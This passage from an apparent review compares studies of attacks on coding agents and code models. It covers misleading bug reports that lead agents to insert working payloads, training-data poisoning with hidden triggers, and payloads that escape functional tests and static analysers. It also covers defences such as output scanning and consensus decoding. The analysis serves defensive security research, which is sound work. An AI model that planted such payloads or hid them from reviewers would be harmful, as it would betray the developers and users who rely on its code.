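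In *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee ran static-analysis tools on patches written without any attack and rejected most of the findings on closer inspection. The tools produced 1,057 findings on SWE-agent's patches, of which 54 survived a majority vote among the tools and 4 survived manual inspection. For OpenHands, 195 findings remained after the vote and 44 after manual inspection, and 35 of those 44 came from just three issues. Many of the rejected findings were in test files, scripts that reproduce the bug, or other files that OpenHands had left in the project by accident.

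Such strict filtering will also discard real weaknesses that only one tool can recognise, so the small number of confirmed flaws is not an estimate of how many there were. But that small number does make it hard to interpret the rates that Peng and colleagues found without an attack, which rest on one language model's judgment.

*SecureVibeBench* (2025) deals with the uncertainty by sorting working patches into separate categories. A patch is "correct but vulnerable" if it contains one particular known flaw, and "correct but suspicious" if it lacks that flaw but a static analyser raises a new warning. If an attack study counted both categories as successes, its joint rate would rise without any change in the agents' behaviour.

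### Why a rerun of the earlier attack found so little

Chen and colleagues also ran the attack by Peng and colleagues on their own 12 pairs. Among the patches that passed the tests, 0% to 5% contained the payload with the Claude models and 11% to 20% with the Gemini models. For Claude Sonnet 4, Peng and colleagues had reported conditional rates of 61.5% with SWE-agent and 67.6% with Mini-SWE-Agent, but both were zero in the rerun.

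Most of this disagreement comes from the difference in targets. The high rates are for CWE-538, while the rerun used CWE-78, which Peng and colleagues did not test. The closest of their four main targets is code injection, for which their conditional rates for Claude Sonnet 4 were 1.6% with SWE-agent and zero with Mini-SWE-Agent, almost the same as in the rerun. In both studies, this attack rarely got Claude Sonnet 4 to write code that runs an attacker's input.

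The judges differ as well. A language model can evaluate whether a log message reveals something private, while Bandit looks only for known risky patterns, and an ordinary log message may match none. If Chen and colleagues had rerun the attack on CWE-538 and kept Bandit as the judge, they might have found few successes even with the same patches.

Chen and colleagues emphasise reachability, reporting that the older attacks they reran often produced a vulnerable function that no other code called. Their static check counts such a function as harmless. Peng and colleagues gave their judge only the patch and the nearby code, so it couldn't always determine whether other code called a vulnerable function. This limitation would matter less for CWE-538, because an agent can put a log message into a function that the program already uses.

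Neither team varied the target, the judge and the reachability rule one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes. A later study, *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026), provides some evidence about the judge. The study tested mini-SWE-agent with three models on 750 misleading bug reports, which covered five types of payload on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and found joint success rates of 48.5% to 54.0%.

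A patch counted as vulnerable only if it contained the intended harmful operation and connected it to the repaired code so that the program would run it. The researchers also ran patches in an isolated container and checked for a harmless marker left by the payload. Because the container supplied the triggering input, this test shows that the payload could run, but not that an outsider could deliver the same input to a deployed program.

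Chen and colleagues ran Bandit on the patches that had passed the tests and contained the payload, and it flagged only 10.4% to 13.2% of them. Semgrep flagged 31.6% to 39.6%. Relying on Bandit alone would have missed about seven in eight of these successful attacks. They could use Bandit because it recognises the command-injection payload in their main experiment. For other weaknesses, a low detection rate may only mean that Bandit has no suitable rule.

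Trad and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SWExploit, reran it on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. The joint success rate was 18.8% to 26.4%. Nearly all patches passed the tests, so the conditional rate was about 20% to 28%, far below the 71% to 91% Chen and colleagues reported. The rerun was not an exact repetition, because the researchers had the original bug reports for only one of the five payload types and reconstructed the rest. They also used different models, and although SWExploit normally adapts the reports to each model, they did not.

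In both reruns, an older attack did much worse when researchers presenting a new one tested it. This could happen even if they ran the older attack carefully, because an attack usually works best on the targets and models its inventors chose, and a team has more reason to refine its own method than a competitor's. The new bug reports also had an advantage, because Trad and colleagues kept only those that had already led another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write and connect the payload.

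Their results also make it less likely that agents are immune to the weaknesses on which Peng and colleagues had little success. Across the five payload types, the joint rate ranged from 40.0% (path traversal with a DeepSeek model) to 64.0% (weak hashing with MiniMax-M2.5). Trad and colleagues think weak hashing succeeds more often because it needs only a small, local change, while code that handles file paths interacts more with the rest of the project and its tests. The payload that runs commands, as SWExploit's does, also had a joint rate of at least 40%, so the near-zero rates for code injection in the earlier study are probably due to how the code was requested in that attack.

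## Whether test passing and attack success really conflict

An attacker who wants payloads in working code faces a trade-off if, among comparable attacks, those that produce more payloads also leave fewer programs that pass their tests. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 46% of tasks when nobody attacks it, and weak, medium and strong versions of one attack put the payload in 20%, 50% and 80% of its patches. If the pass rates under the three versions are 44%, 38% and 30%, there is a trade-off. If the pass rate is 40% under all three, the attack lowers it by six points at every strength, and there is no trade-off. This might happen if, for example, misleading text in a bug report confuses the agent about the bug whether or not it goes on to write the payload. The attacker then has no reason to choose a weaker version, because the strongest one loses no more working code.

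A badly made attack can fail both to keep the tests passing and to insert its payload. Chen and colleagues compared SWExploit with two older methods, BugInject and RedCodeAgent, which they adapted to bug reports. Mini-SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 48% of tasks with or without SWExploit, which put the payload in 79% of all the agent's patches. Under BugInject the agent passed on 34% of tasks, and 3% of its patches contained the payload. Under RedCodeAgent it passed on 21%, and none did. Chen and colleagues think the older methods changed the bug description so much that the agent had trouble understanding it.

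They also removed each of SWExploit's three components in turn, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and each removal lowered both the pass rate and the payload rate. The complete attack had a pass rate of 42% and a payload rate of 77%. With one component removed, the pass rates were 40%, 35% and 25%, and the payload rates were 53%, 1% and 31%, respectively.

Across these attacks, payload rates and test pass rates would tend to rise together, mostly because some attacks were better made than others. A failed attack gives no information about what the best one has to sacrifice. To measure a trade-off, researchers would have to vary the strength of one well-made attack and test the same outputs for both function and payload. The different text lengths in INSEC and the two amounts of poison in Kerkoporta come close, but neither study checked whether the outputs with a payload also did the requested job.

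### What two separate averages can establish

If a study reports a pass rate and a payload rate for the same patches, the joint success rate has to lie within certain limits. Let P be the share of patches that pass, V the share that contain the payload, and J the share that do both. Then:

max(0, P + V − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(P, V)

The upper limit holds because the patches that both pass the tests and contain the payload can't outnumber the patches that pass or the patches that contain the payload. The lower limit holds because only a fraction 1 − V of the patches lack the payload, so any passing patches beyond that fraction must contain it.

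For SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, Chen and colleagues report P = 0.45 and V = 0.83, so J must be between 0.28 and 0.45. If passing and carrying the payload were independent, meaning that patches with the payload passed exactly as often as patches without it, J would be 0.45 × 0.83, or about 0.37. The paper also reports that 87% of the passing patches contained the payload, which gives 0.45 × 0.87, or about 0.39. On 300 tasks, these rates correspond to roughly the following numbers of patches:

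| | With payload | Without payload | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 117 | 18 | 135 |
| Failed the tests | 132 | 33 | 165 |
| Total | 249 | 51 | 300 |

The payload appeared in 87% of the passing patches and 80% of the failing ones. If it often broke the code, it would be rarer among the passing patches. The seven-point difference may be chance, since its margin of error is about eight points either way. Across all 12 pairs of agent and model, the payload was more common among passing patches than among all patches in eight pairs and less common in four. The largest difference among those four was for mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 74% of passing patches and 79% of all patches contained the payload.

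These figures suggest that SWExploit's payload rarely breaks the fix it arrives with, as one would expect of an attack that keeps harmful behaviour away from ordinary inputs. They don't prove that the payload costs nothing, because some bugs are easier than others. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones:

| | Patches with payload | Of these, passed | Patches without payload | Of these, passed |
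|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 90 | 72 (80%) | 10 | 10 (100%) |
| Hard tasks | 50 | 5 (10%) | 50 | 15 (30%) |
| All tasks | 140 | 77 (55%) | 60 | 25 (42%) |

In this invented case, the pass rate is 20 points lower for patches with the payload than for those without it, on both easy and hard tasks. Patches with the payload still pass more often overall, because the agent writes most of its payloads on easy tasks. In the same way, test passing and attack success can look nearly independent across all tasks even when a payload makes a patch less likely to pass at each level of difficulty.

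The calculation also uses only patches written under attack. If a misleading report makes every patch worse by the same small amount, comparing patches with and without the payload won't reveal the drop in quality. Researchers can detect it only by running the same agent on the same tasks without the attack.

### Pass rates that start at 100%

Peng and colleagues kept only the tasks each agent had already solved, so every agent's pass rate before the attack was 100%. Under attack, the pass rates ranged from 57.5% to 93.0%. Some of that drop would have happened without the attack, because an agent that solves a task once may fail it the next time.

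Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 tasks and a 30% chance of solving each of 50 others. On the first run it solves about 45 of the first group and 15 of the second, and the researchers keep only those 60. On a second run, with no attack, it solves about 90% of the 45 and 30% of the 15, for a total of about 45 of the 60. The pass rate appears to fall from 100% to 75%, though neither the agent nor the tasks have changed. In general, if s is the agent's chance of solving a task, the expected pass rate on the second run is the average of s² divided by the average of s, with both averages taken over all the original tasks.

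One of the paper's smaller experiments suggests how large this effect was. Peng and colleagues ran mini-SWE-agent without any attack but with one added sentence of general advice about writing secure code. Their published rates imply that Qwen3-Coder passed on 82% to 88% of the tasks it had solved before, and Kimi K2 on 86% to 90%. (These are ranges because the published figures are rounded.) In the matching runs with an attack and no advice, Qwen3-Coder passed on 60% to 76% and Kimi K2 on 80% to 84%, depending on the target weakness. For Kimi K2, half or more of the apparent damage may therefore be ordinary variation between runs. The advice itself could have lowered the pass rate slightly, so this estimate is rough.

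All four attacks in the main experiment started from the same selected tasks, so they are easier to compare with one another than with the artificial 100%. Averaged over the 12 pairs, 48% of passing patches contained the target weakness under the CWE-538 attack (sensitive information in accessible files), compared with 1% under the SQL injection attack. The CWE-538 attack also had a lower average pass rate than SQL injection (76.4% compared with 80.9%), and its pass rate was lower in 10 of the 12 pairs.

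This is the best sign of a trade-off in either study, but it is small. It could have another cause, since the two attacks involve different code, and extra log messages might break a test that checks a program's output. The SQL injection figures also suggest that payloads did not cause most of the 24-point fall under the CWE-538 attack. Pass rates fell by 19 points under the SQL injection attack, even though passing patches hardly ever contained a payload. More of the failing patches may have contained one, but Peng and colleagues report payloads only among passing patches, so the independence calculation isn't possible for their results.

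Chen and colleagues avoided the selection problem by also running the agents on unaltered bug reports, so their average fall of four points is a fairer estimate of how much an attack lowers the pass rate. Estimates for a single pair are still imprecise. For pass rates near 45%, the difference between two runs of 300 tasks has a margin of error of about eight points, though comparing the runs task by task would usually narrow it.

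The ten-point fall for mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro is doubtful for another reason. The same paper later compares the attack with and without a defence, and there it lists the undefended pass rate as 40% instead of 30%, although the payload rates match those given earlier. If the later figure is right, the attack did not lower this pair's pass rate.

### A rate that rests on 33 patches

The highest conditional vulnerability rate that Chen and colleagues report is 91%, for mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it comes from only about 33 passing patches, 30 of which contained the payload. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably consistent with that result, runs from about 76% to 97%. Claude Sonnet 4's rate with the same agent was 78%, based on about 144 passing patches, so its interval is narrower, from about 71% to 84%. Because the two intervals overlap, it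 is uncertain whether the payload is more common in Gemini's working patches.

The 91% is also the highest of 12 imprecise results, so it is probably partly luck. If Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment, the figure would probably fall, even if the attack worked just as well.

The study by Peng and colleagues also has too few passing patches to establish whether OpenHands or SWE-agent is more likely to include CWE-538 in a working patch. With Claude Sonnet 4, 30 of OpenHands's 42 passing patches contained the weakness (71.4%, with an interval of about 56% to 83%), compared with 40 of SWE-agent's 65 (61.5%, with an interval of about 49% to 72%).

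These intervals account only for the limited number of patches. They don't account for errors in the test results or the payload check, or for the possibility that bugs in other projects would give different results.

### Do abler models pay less?

A more capable model may be better at fixing the bug properly while also writing what the attacker wants. Jenko and colleagues found some support for this in completion tools, where the strongest engines lost almost none of their ordinary performance.

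The results for SWExploit are mixed. With SWE-agent, the cost fell with each newer Claude model, as the idea predicts. With the other two agents, it did not:

| Agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 26% to 16% | 41% to 32% | 46% to 45% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 17% to 17% | 42% to 41% | 48% to 48% |
| ExpeRepair | – | 41% to 38% | 53% to 48% |

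The figures, from Chen and colleagues, are pass rates without and with the attack. They show no consistent link between a model's capability and how much its pass rate falls. The first row suggests that the loss disappears as models improve, but in the second the weakest model loses nothing, and in the third the stronger model loses slightly more. Among the Gemini models, the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than Gemini 2.0 Flash with mini-SWE-agent, at least by the main results, but less with SWE-agent.

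Attacks can also substantially lower the pass rates of newer models. Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) report in *AKRASIA* that an attack with a 61.7% success rate on Claude Sonnet 5 lowered the model's pass rate from 95.4% to 85.2%. On GPT-5.5, they report an attack success rate of 55.2% and a drop in pass rate from 94.6% to 80.8%.

A more capable model may also be better at recognising and refusing harmful requests, so the attacker would gain little from its skill. That would count against the claim by Peng and colleagues that better instruction-following makes models easier to mislead. Claude Sonnet 4 often complied with their logging request but rarely with the others, so greater ability may make a model more likely to comply with requests that look harmless and more likely to refuse those that don't.

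None of these comparisons isolates the effect of ability. The three Claude models differ in age and training as well as skill, and the Gemini models come from another company with its own methods. A developer may have trained a later model to resist misleading instructions, or to follow long ones more closely. Newer models may also have memorized the human fixes for some SWE-bench tasks, as OpenAI found when it examined leading models. A model could then appear robust to a misleading report because it had memorized the correct fix.

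A cleaner test would compare models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way at the same time. The three sizes of StarCoder2 in the INSEC study come close, but the share of ordinary performance they kept did not rise steadily with size.

### Insecure code without an attacker

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes to measure how often coding agents write working but insecure code when nobody is attacking them. They started from published fixes for security flaws in Python projects. For each of the 186 tasks, they removed the feature that had contained the flaw and asked an agent to rewrite it. The request described what the feature should do without mentioning the flaw.

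Zhao and colleagues then ran each solution through two groups of tests, an average of 67 for function and 3.5 for security. They kept a task only if the original human code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both. Every task therefore includes at least one example of insecure code that works.

SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 passed the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks, but passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%. About 79% of its working solutions were therefore insecure. Across the study's 12 combinations of agent and model, that share ranged from 59% to 86%.

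One of these solutions was for Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The agent had to write a function that checks a password. Its version gave the right answers, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password. The secure version deliberately spends about as long on such accounts as on a normal check. An outsider who measures response times could use the difference to work out which usernames exist.

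Zhao and colleagues chose features that a human programmer had already written insecurely, so the 79% doesn't apply to code in general. Peng and colleagues found the four weaknesses they studied in at most 6.0% of passing patches when nobody was attacking. They used ordinary bug fixes and a language model as the judge, while SusVibes uses risky features and tests written for each flaw. The base rate of insecure code evidently depends heavily on the task and on how the code is checked.

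SusVibes also bears on the supposed conflict between passing tests and carrying a payload. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues told SWE-agent to identify likely security risks before writing any code. This raised the share of solutions that passed both the functional and security tests from 11.8% to 14.5%, but lowered the share that passed the functional tests from 57.0% to 50.0%. If an attacker's payload is a common insecure shortcut, the attacker may only need to encourage something the agent often does anyway.

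Newer models do better on SusVibes, though most of their working code is still insecure. Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (September 2026) reports that Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 passed the functional tests on 87.2% of tasks and both the functional and security tests on 37.4%, so about 57% of its working solutions were insecure. Endor Labs sells security products, which gives it an interest in such findings. Its researcher Compagna warned in June, in *Recall, not reasoning* (2026), that some agents had raised their security scores by recalling published fixes or finding information left in the workspace.

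### Weaknesses copied from existing code

The code already in a project affects how secure an agent's new code is. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents the same task several times and changed only the security of the surrounding code. In one experiment, agents wrote 96 web applications in folders next to finished applications that the task didn't require them to use. Compared with having no neighbouring applications, the share of results that were both correct and secure was 3.4 percentage points lower, on average, when the neighbours were insecure and 4.4 points higher when they were secure.

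The effect was much larger in real C and C++ projects, where agents had to read the rest of the project to fill in a missing piece of code. Sun and colleagues made two versions of each of 20 tasks, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one where it was insecure. Across five models, the share of successful results was 25 to 49 percentage points lower in the insecure version, and 35.4 points lower on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

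A result counted as successful if the project compiled and a known attack input didn't trigger the flaw, so this experiment is weak evidence that the new code worked correctly. These tasks also had no version without examples, so the difference combines the harm from insecure examples with the benefit of secure ones.

When the researchers asked three of the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. These explanations may not reveal what caused the choice, but they are consistent with the experiment, in which only the surrounding code had changed.

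### Attributing a weakness to an attack

Agents also produce weaknesses without being attacked, so researchers need to measure how often that happens. If a weakness appears in a share v of patches under attack and a share b of patches without one, the attack accounts for about (v − b)/v of the cases. In the study by Peng and colleagues, CWE-538 appeared in 61.5% of the passing patches from SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 under attack and in 1.4% without it, so the attack accounts for almost all of the cases. In the smaller experiment with Qwen3-Coder, the attack doubled the joint rate, so it accounts for about half.

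When attack success rates are low, an apparent success may be a weakness the agent would have written without the attack. The same judge found SQL injection in 2.2% of the passing patches that mini-SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote without an attack, and in none of those it wrote under attack. Chen and colleagues give no payload rate for unaltered bug reports in their main results. But the weaker attacks they tested put the payload in at most 20% of passing patches by the same check, so ordinary weaknesses can't explain most of SWExploit's success rates of 71% to 91%.

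The comparison is fair only if researchers test the attack and measure the base rate on the same projects, since an agent working among insecure code will write more insecure code even without an attack. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of the existing code for the effect of the attack.

In an actual project, an attack is hard to recognise from a single patch because malicious bug reports are rare. Suppose that one bug report in 10,000 is malicious, and that 50% of malicious reports and 4% of honest ones lead to a weakness in the patch. Only about one in 800 patches with a weakness would then come from an attack. A maintainer who found one would need other evidence, such as the wording of the bug report, before suspecting anyone.

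Copying could also cause an attacker's payload to appear in response to honest requests. Sun and colleagues did not study deliberate attacks, but they point out that one vulnerable piece of code, whoever wrote it, can become a template for later code. An attacker's payload might spread the same way.

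## Checks that find working payloads, and what they cost

Functional tests miss any payload that leaves the tested results unchanged, so a project can add checks on other things, such as how the code does its job, what it does on unusual inputs, or which lines the tests never reach. People who download a model can also examine it before they use it. Each of these checks raises false alarms, takes computing time, or rejects or damages working code.

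### Tests written for security

The two tests for the database lookup check which record comes back. A security test can check how the function gets it. In the test below, `recording_db` is a stand-in for the database that stores the text of the last command it received:

```python
def test_name_stays_out_of_command(recording_db):
    find_user(recording_db, "Alice")
    assert "Alice" not in recording_db.last_command
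```

The unsafe version fails the test and the safe version passes. The test doesn't need hostile input, because an ordinary name is enough to reveal the insecure method. But it would also reject a function that neutralises every dangerous character in the name before inserting it. And it checks for only one weakness, so somebody has to anticipate each weakness and write a test for it.

A benchmark can score function and security together by running both kinds of test on the same program. CodeSecEval, which Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, used for an audit of three defences, has 180 Python tasks covering 44 types of weakness. Each task comes with a description, an insecure solution, a secure solution and a set of unit tests. The tests check that the program does the job and that the weakness is absent, and a program succeeds only if it passes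 all of them. Applied to the database lookup, this kind of scoring gives:

| Version of `find_user` | Functional tests | Security test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| Unsafe | Fail none | Fail | No |
| Always returns `None` | Fail | Pass | No |

The third version never contacts the database, so no name can end up in a command. A benchmark that measured only security would give it a perfect score.

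SusVibes, the benchmark of risky features, keeps its functional and security tests in separate groups, so its results distinguish code that works but is insecure from code that is broken. CodeSecEval uses the same tests for both purposes, so a failed test may mean that the code is insecure or that it doesn't work.

### More inputs, unused lines and known patterns

Fuzzing runs a program on inputs for which nobody has worked out the correct output. The tester can look for crashes and timeouts, or compare the program's outputs with those of a trusted version, as Liu and colleagues did.

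Fuzzing would soon expose the unsafe lookup. If each test name consists of ten characters drawn at random from the 95 on an English keyboard, about 10% of names contain an apostrophe, which will usually cause a database error. There is a 99% chance that at least one of the first 44 names contains one. The same fuzzer would almost never produce one particular name out of about 60 billion billion, so a coverage report is more likely than fuzzing to reveal a payload that runs only for that name.

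A language model can also review the code, and recent models are much better at this than older ones. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) assembled 300 vulnerable programs covering 15 weaknesses. Half were disguised to escape static analysers, and the other half to escape both static analysers and GPT-4. Without a hint about what to look for, GPT-4 found the weakness in 36% of the first half and 12% of the second, while GPT-5 mini found it in 94.7% of each. When the prompt named the weakness, GPT-5 mini found it in 100% of the first half and 98% of the second.

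Every program in that test was vulnerable, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a reviewer that flagged every program as vulnerable would have scored 100%.

The table sets these checks against the four kinds of payload:

| Check | Insecure method | Side effect | Behaviour on rare inputs only | Excessive time or memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security tests | Found if a test covers that weakness | Found if a test watches files and connections | Usually missed | Found if a test measures them |
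| Fuzzing | Often found, if the fault is easy to recognise | Found if the sandbox records it | Missed if the input is rare enough | Found if slow inputs are common |
| Coverage of new lines | Missed | Missed if it happens on every call | Found if it has its own lines | Missed if the tests run those lines |
| Static analyser | Found if it matches a known pattern | Found if it matches a known pattern | Found if the harmful operation matches a known pattern | Usually missed |
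| Human or model reviewer | Found if the reviewer knows the weakness | Often visible in the code | Often visible as a condition unrelated to the task | Hard to see by reading |

### Secure-looking code that does not work

Several research groups have tried to make code models write secure code in the first place. Tessa and colleagues audited three of these methods, which work in different ways:

- SVEN puts a learned prefix, a short sequence of number vectors, in front of the request. The prefix pushes the model towards secure code.
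- SafeCoder trains the model further on 465 security examples in six programming languages, mixed with general instructions.
- PromSec leaves the model alone and rewrites the request. It asks GPT-3.5 Turbo for code and scans the result. If the scan finds a weakness, a second network repairs the code, and PromSec turns the repaired version into a new request. The loop ends when the scan finds nothing or a limit is reached.

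SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec all do well on their original security measures. In the audit, the share of code rated secure by those measures was 93.7% for one SVEN model, 89.0% for SafeCoder and 88% for PromSec. The measures rely on static analysers, and whether the code works is tested separately, if at all.

The audit then gave all three the same CodeSecEval tasks and checked every program with two static analysers (CodeQL and Bandit), a GPT-4o reviewer and the benchmark's tests. The percentages below are shares of all the programs each method should have produced. The last row is calculated from the three above it.

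| Result | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Passed the tests for function and security | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Ran, but failed a test | 27.6% | 33.4% | 26.7% |
| Did not run correctly | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| No program produced | 20.6% | 26.6% | 0% |

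PromSec has the best CodeQL score and also the most programs that don't run. In one task, the program had to read data from a web request. PromSec's version treated the request as a different type of object and crashed on the first test. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all classed it as secure, which may be correct, because a program that crashes immediately has little opportunity to leak anything. In another task, PromSec wrote good code for creating an encryption key but left out the function the task required, so every test failed.

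Tessa and colleagues conclude that static analysers overestimate security by a factor of 7 to 21. The comparison is unfair because CodeQL checks only for weaknesses, while a program must both work and be secure to pass the tests. GPT-4o's figures are closer to the test results, but partly by coincidence. It classed 79.2% of PromSec's programs as insecure, whereas they failed the tests mainly because they didn't run.

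The audit also reports a stricter score for programs that pass the tests and every other check. These rates are 7.0%, 10.2% and 15.5%, which is impossible under that definition, because the stricter score can't be higher than the pass rate on the tests. The test pass rates, which range from 3.0% to 13.3%, are safer to rely on.

It is hard to tell how much of the failure the defences caused, because the CodeSecEval results include no figures for the same models without a defence, and the models are weak. On HumanEval, the three sizes of the model underlying SVEN had a pass@1 of 6.7%, 14.0% and 18.6% on their own, and 6.0%, 11.7% and 16.9% with SVEN. A loss of one or two points can't explain why so few of SVEN's programs succeeded on CodeSecEval, and most of the programs would probably have failed without SVEN too.

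PromSec's results on reworded tasks are better evidence that a security score can rise while the code gets worse. When the researchers reversed the security advice in a task's comments, the share of programs that passed CodeQL rose from 98.5% to 99.4%, and the share that didn't run rose from 60.0% to 70.8%. When they rephrased the comments as a beginner's questions, the shares were 99.6% and 76.0%. Given the same questions, SafeCoder produced no program for more than half of the tasks.

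PromSec's own evaluation had tested 20 programs for functionality by fuzzing, and all of them passed. That would be practically impossible if 60% of programs were broken, so the fuzzing must have used easier programs or a more lenient standard than CodeSecEval did.

A vulnerability rate alone doesn't show whether a defence has reduced the number of working, secure programs. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 70 work, and 28 of those 70 contain a weakness. With a defence, only 35 of the 100 work, and 14 of those contain the weakness. The number of working programs with the weakness has halved, but so has the number that are both working and secure, from 42 to 21. The conditional vulnerability rate, which is the share of working programs with the weakness, is 40% in both cases. A defence study therefore has to report how many programs are both working and secure, with and without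 the defence.

### Scanning a model for a planted payload

Someone who downloads a model may want to know whether it is poisoned before using it. CodeScan, a scanner developed by Yan and colleagues, needs only the model's output, not its weights, its training data or the trigger. It relies on a poisoned model's tendency to write the rest of the payload once the first token appears, even without the trigger.

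The scan goes through these steps:

1. The defender names a weakness and supplies ordinary pieces of code that stop just before the point where that weakness could occur. The experiments used 20 for each weakness.
2. The scanner adds one candidate token to the end of each piece and lets the model continue. It repeats this for every token in a large vocabulary.
3. For each token, it compares the 20 continuations line by line. It replaces variable names and values with placeholders first, so that two lines with the same structure count as equal.
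4. If one structure clearly dominates, GPT-5 mini checks it for the named weakness. If the weakness is there, the scanner reports the model as poisoned and displays the recovered code.

The third step is needed because the names in a payload may change each time the model generates it. The fourth is needed because models also repeat harmless code, such as a list of the months. An earlier scanner, designed for ordinary text, looked for repeated wording and raised false alarms in 70% of cases where a code model was clean.

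In the main experiments, CodeScan examined 84 poisoned and 27 clean models, each with about seven billion parameters. The researchers summarise its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of poisoned models that the scan catches. Then:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is 1 when there are no errors, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. For one of the three weaknesses, precision was 93.3% and recall was 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.97. The average F1 over all three was about 0.98.

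F1 depends on the share of poisoned models in the sample, which was three quarters here. The scan raised a false alarm on 7.4% of clean models. Suppose one in 100 downloaded models is poisoned and a company scans 1,000. Even if the scan caught all ten poisoned models, it would also flag about 73 clean ones. Only about one alarm in eight would be correct, and F1 would fall to about 0.21. The 7.4% is uncertain because the study had so few clean models. It also applies to scanning for one weakness at a time, so scanning for a dozen would produce more false alarms.

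A scan took 58 minutes on average, and about four hours for the slowest group of models. Sending every set of continuations to GPT-5 mini without the structural comparison took three times as long and raised slightly more false alarms. The scan doesn't change the model, so it has no effect on working code, but users lose the good models that it wrongly flags.

CodeScan's main gap is that the defender must list the weaknesses to look for, and it misses payloads of any other kind. Yan and colleagues argue that attackers usually choose well-known weaknesses, which is true of the attacks they tested. In one experiment, they planted three differently structured versions of the same weakness in a single model. The scan found two and missed the third, which rarely appeared in the model's output even with the trigger. They also found that the scan could still detect a payload when the poisoning was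 too light for the attack to work reliably, but in that experiment they gave the scanner the payload's first token.

### Discounting words that do not affect function

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* describes a defence that works while a model is writing Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. A payload in a chip is expensive because nobody can patch the chip after manufacture. The payload in the experiments is a small extra circuit that leaves the chip's outputs unchanged, so the design still passes every functional test.

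The defence assumes that an attacker will hide the trigger in words that don't affect what the chip does, such as a request for tidy or high-quality code. A trigger in a functional requirement, such as the number of bits, might change the chip's behaviour and fail its tests. It might also be too rare in real requests to be of use. The method has three steps:

1. A small separate model reduces the request to its functional requirements.
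2. For each token, the code model calculates a score for every possible next token twice, once from the full request and once from the reduced one.
3. The method blends the two sets of scores. The more they differ, the less weight the full request gets.

If D is the typical difference between the two sets of scores, the combined score is:

reduced score + e^(−βD) × (full score − reduced score)

The setting β (1.5 by default) controls how strict the defence is. At the default, the full request keeps 86% of its influence when the two requests lead to nearly the same scores (D = 0.1), but only 5% when the scores differ widely (D = 2). A trigger should change the scores a lot, unlike a harmless word about style.

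The paper offers a proof that this limits any attacker. If the trigger shifts the scores by an amount Δ, and D equals Δ, then the shift that survives is Δe^(−βΔ). This is never more than 1/(βe), or about 0.25 at the default setting, because a larger shift also raises D and so is reduced more. The proof is weaker evidence than the experiments because D need not equal Δ. D is the root mean square over all possible tokens, so a change to a few scores hardly affects it. If a model chooses among 10,000 tokens and a trigger raises only one score, by 10, then D is 0.1 and most of the shift survives.

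The researchers poisoned three models with three kinds of trigger. Without a defence, the payload appeared in about 89% of triggered cases on VerilogEval (156 tasks), including cases where the design didn't work. The defence reduced this to 2.16%. On ResBench (56 tasks), the paper reports a fall to 1.39%, but one model's results match a stricter setting than the default. The average at the default setting is 2.57%.

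The next table gives pass@1 on VerilogEval, averaged over the three triggers. The two columns for poisoned models use requests that contain a trigger.

| Model | Trained on clean data | Poisoned, no defence | Poisoned, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 35.3% | 35.9% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 42.3% | 41.9% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 41.7% | 45.9% | 44.7% |

The defence made almost no difference to working code for the last two models. The eight-point gain for CodeLlama is doubtful because two of its defended scores for separate triggers, 43.18% and 47.62%, don't match any whole number of successes out of 156. The researchers may have scored it on a smaller set of tasks. They also give no results for the defence on requests without a trigger, which are the requests an honest user would send.

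An extreme version of the method gradually shifted all the weight from the full request to the design's name and its list of inputs and outputs. With Qwen2.5-Coder, attack success fell from 92% to zero, but pass@1 also fell, from 45.9% to 17.1%, because the remaining information didn't fully specify what the user wanted. An adder and a multiplier, for example, can have the same inputs and outputs.

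Calculating the scores twice would roughly double the computing time, though the researchers offset part of the increase with faster software. A design of 512 tokens takes about 1.5 seconds on a single graphics card. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need access to the model's scores for all tokens and a reducing model for the language in question. Many commercial services don't provide those scores. Two engineers judged 80 of 100 reduced requests to be complete and three to be failures.

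The paper acknowledges that the reduction would not remove a trigger in a functional requirement. It also might not remove a trigger that isn't in the request's wording, such as the formatting style that Tran and colleagues used.

### Repairing a model after one failure

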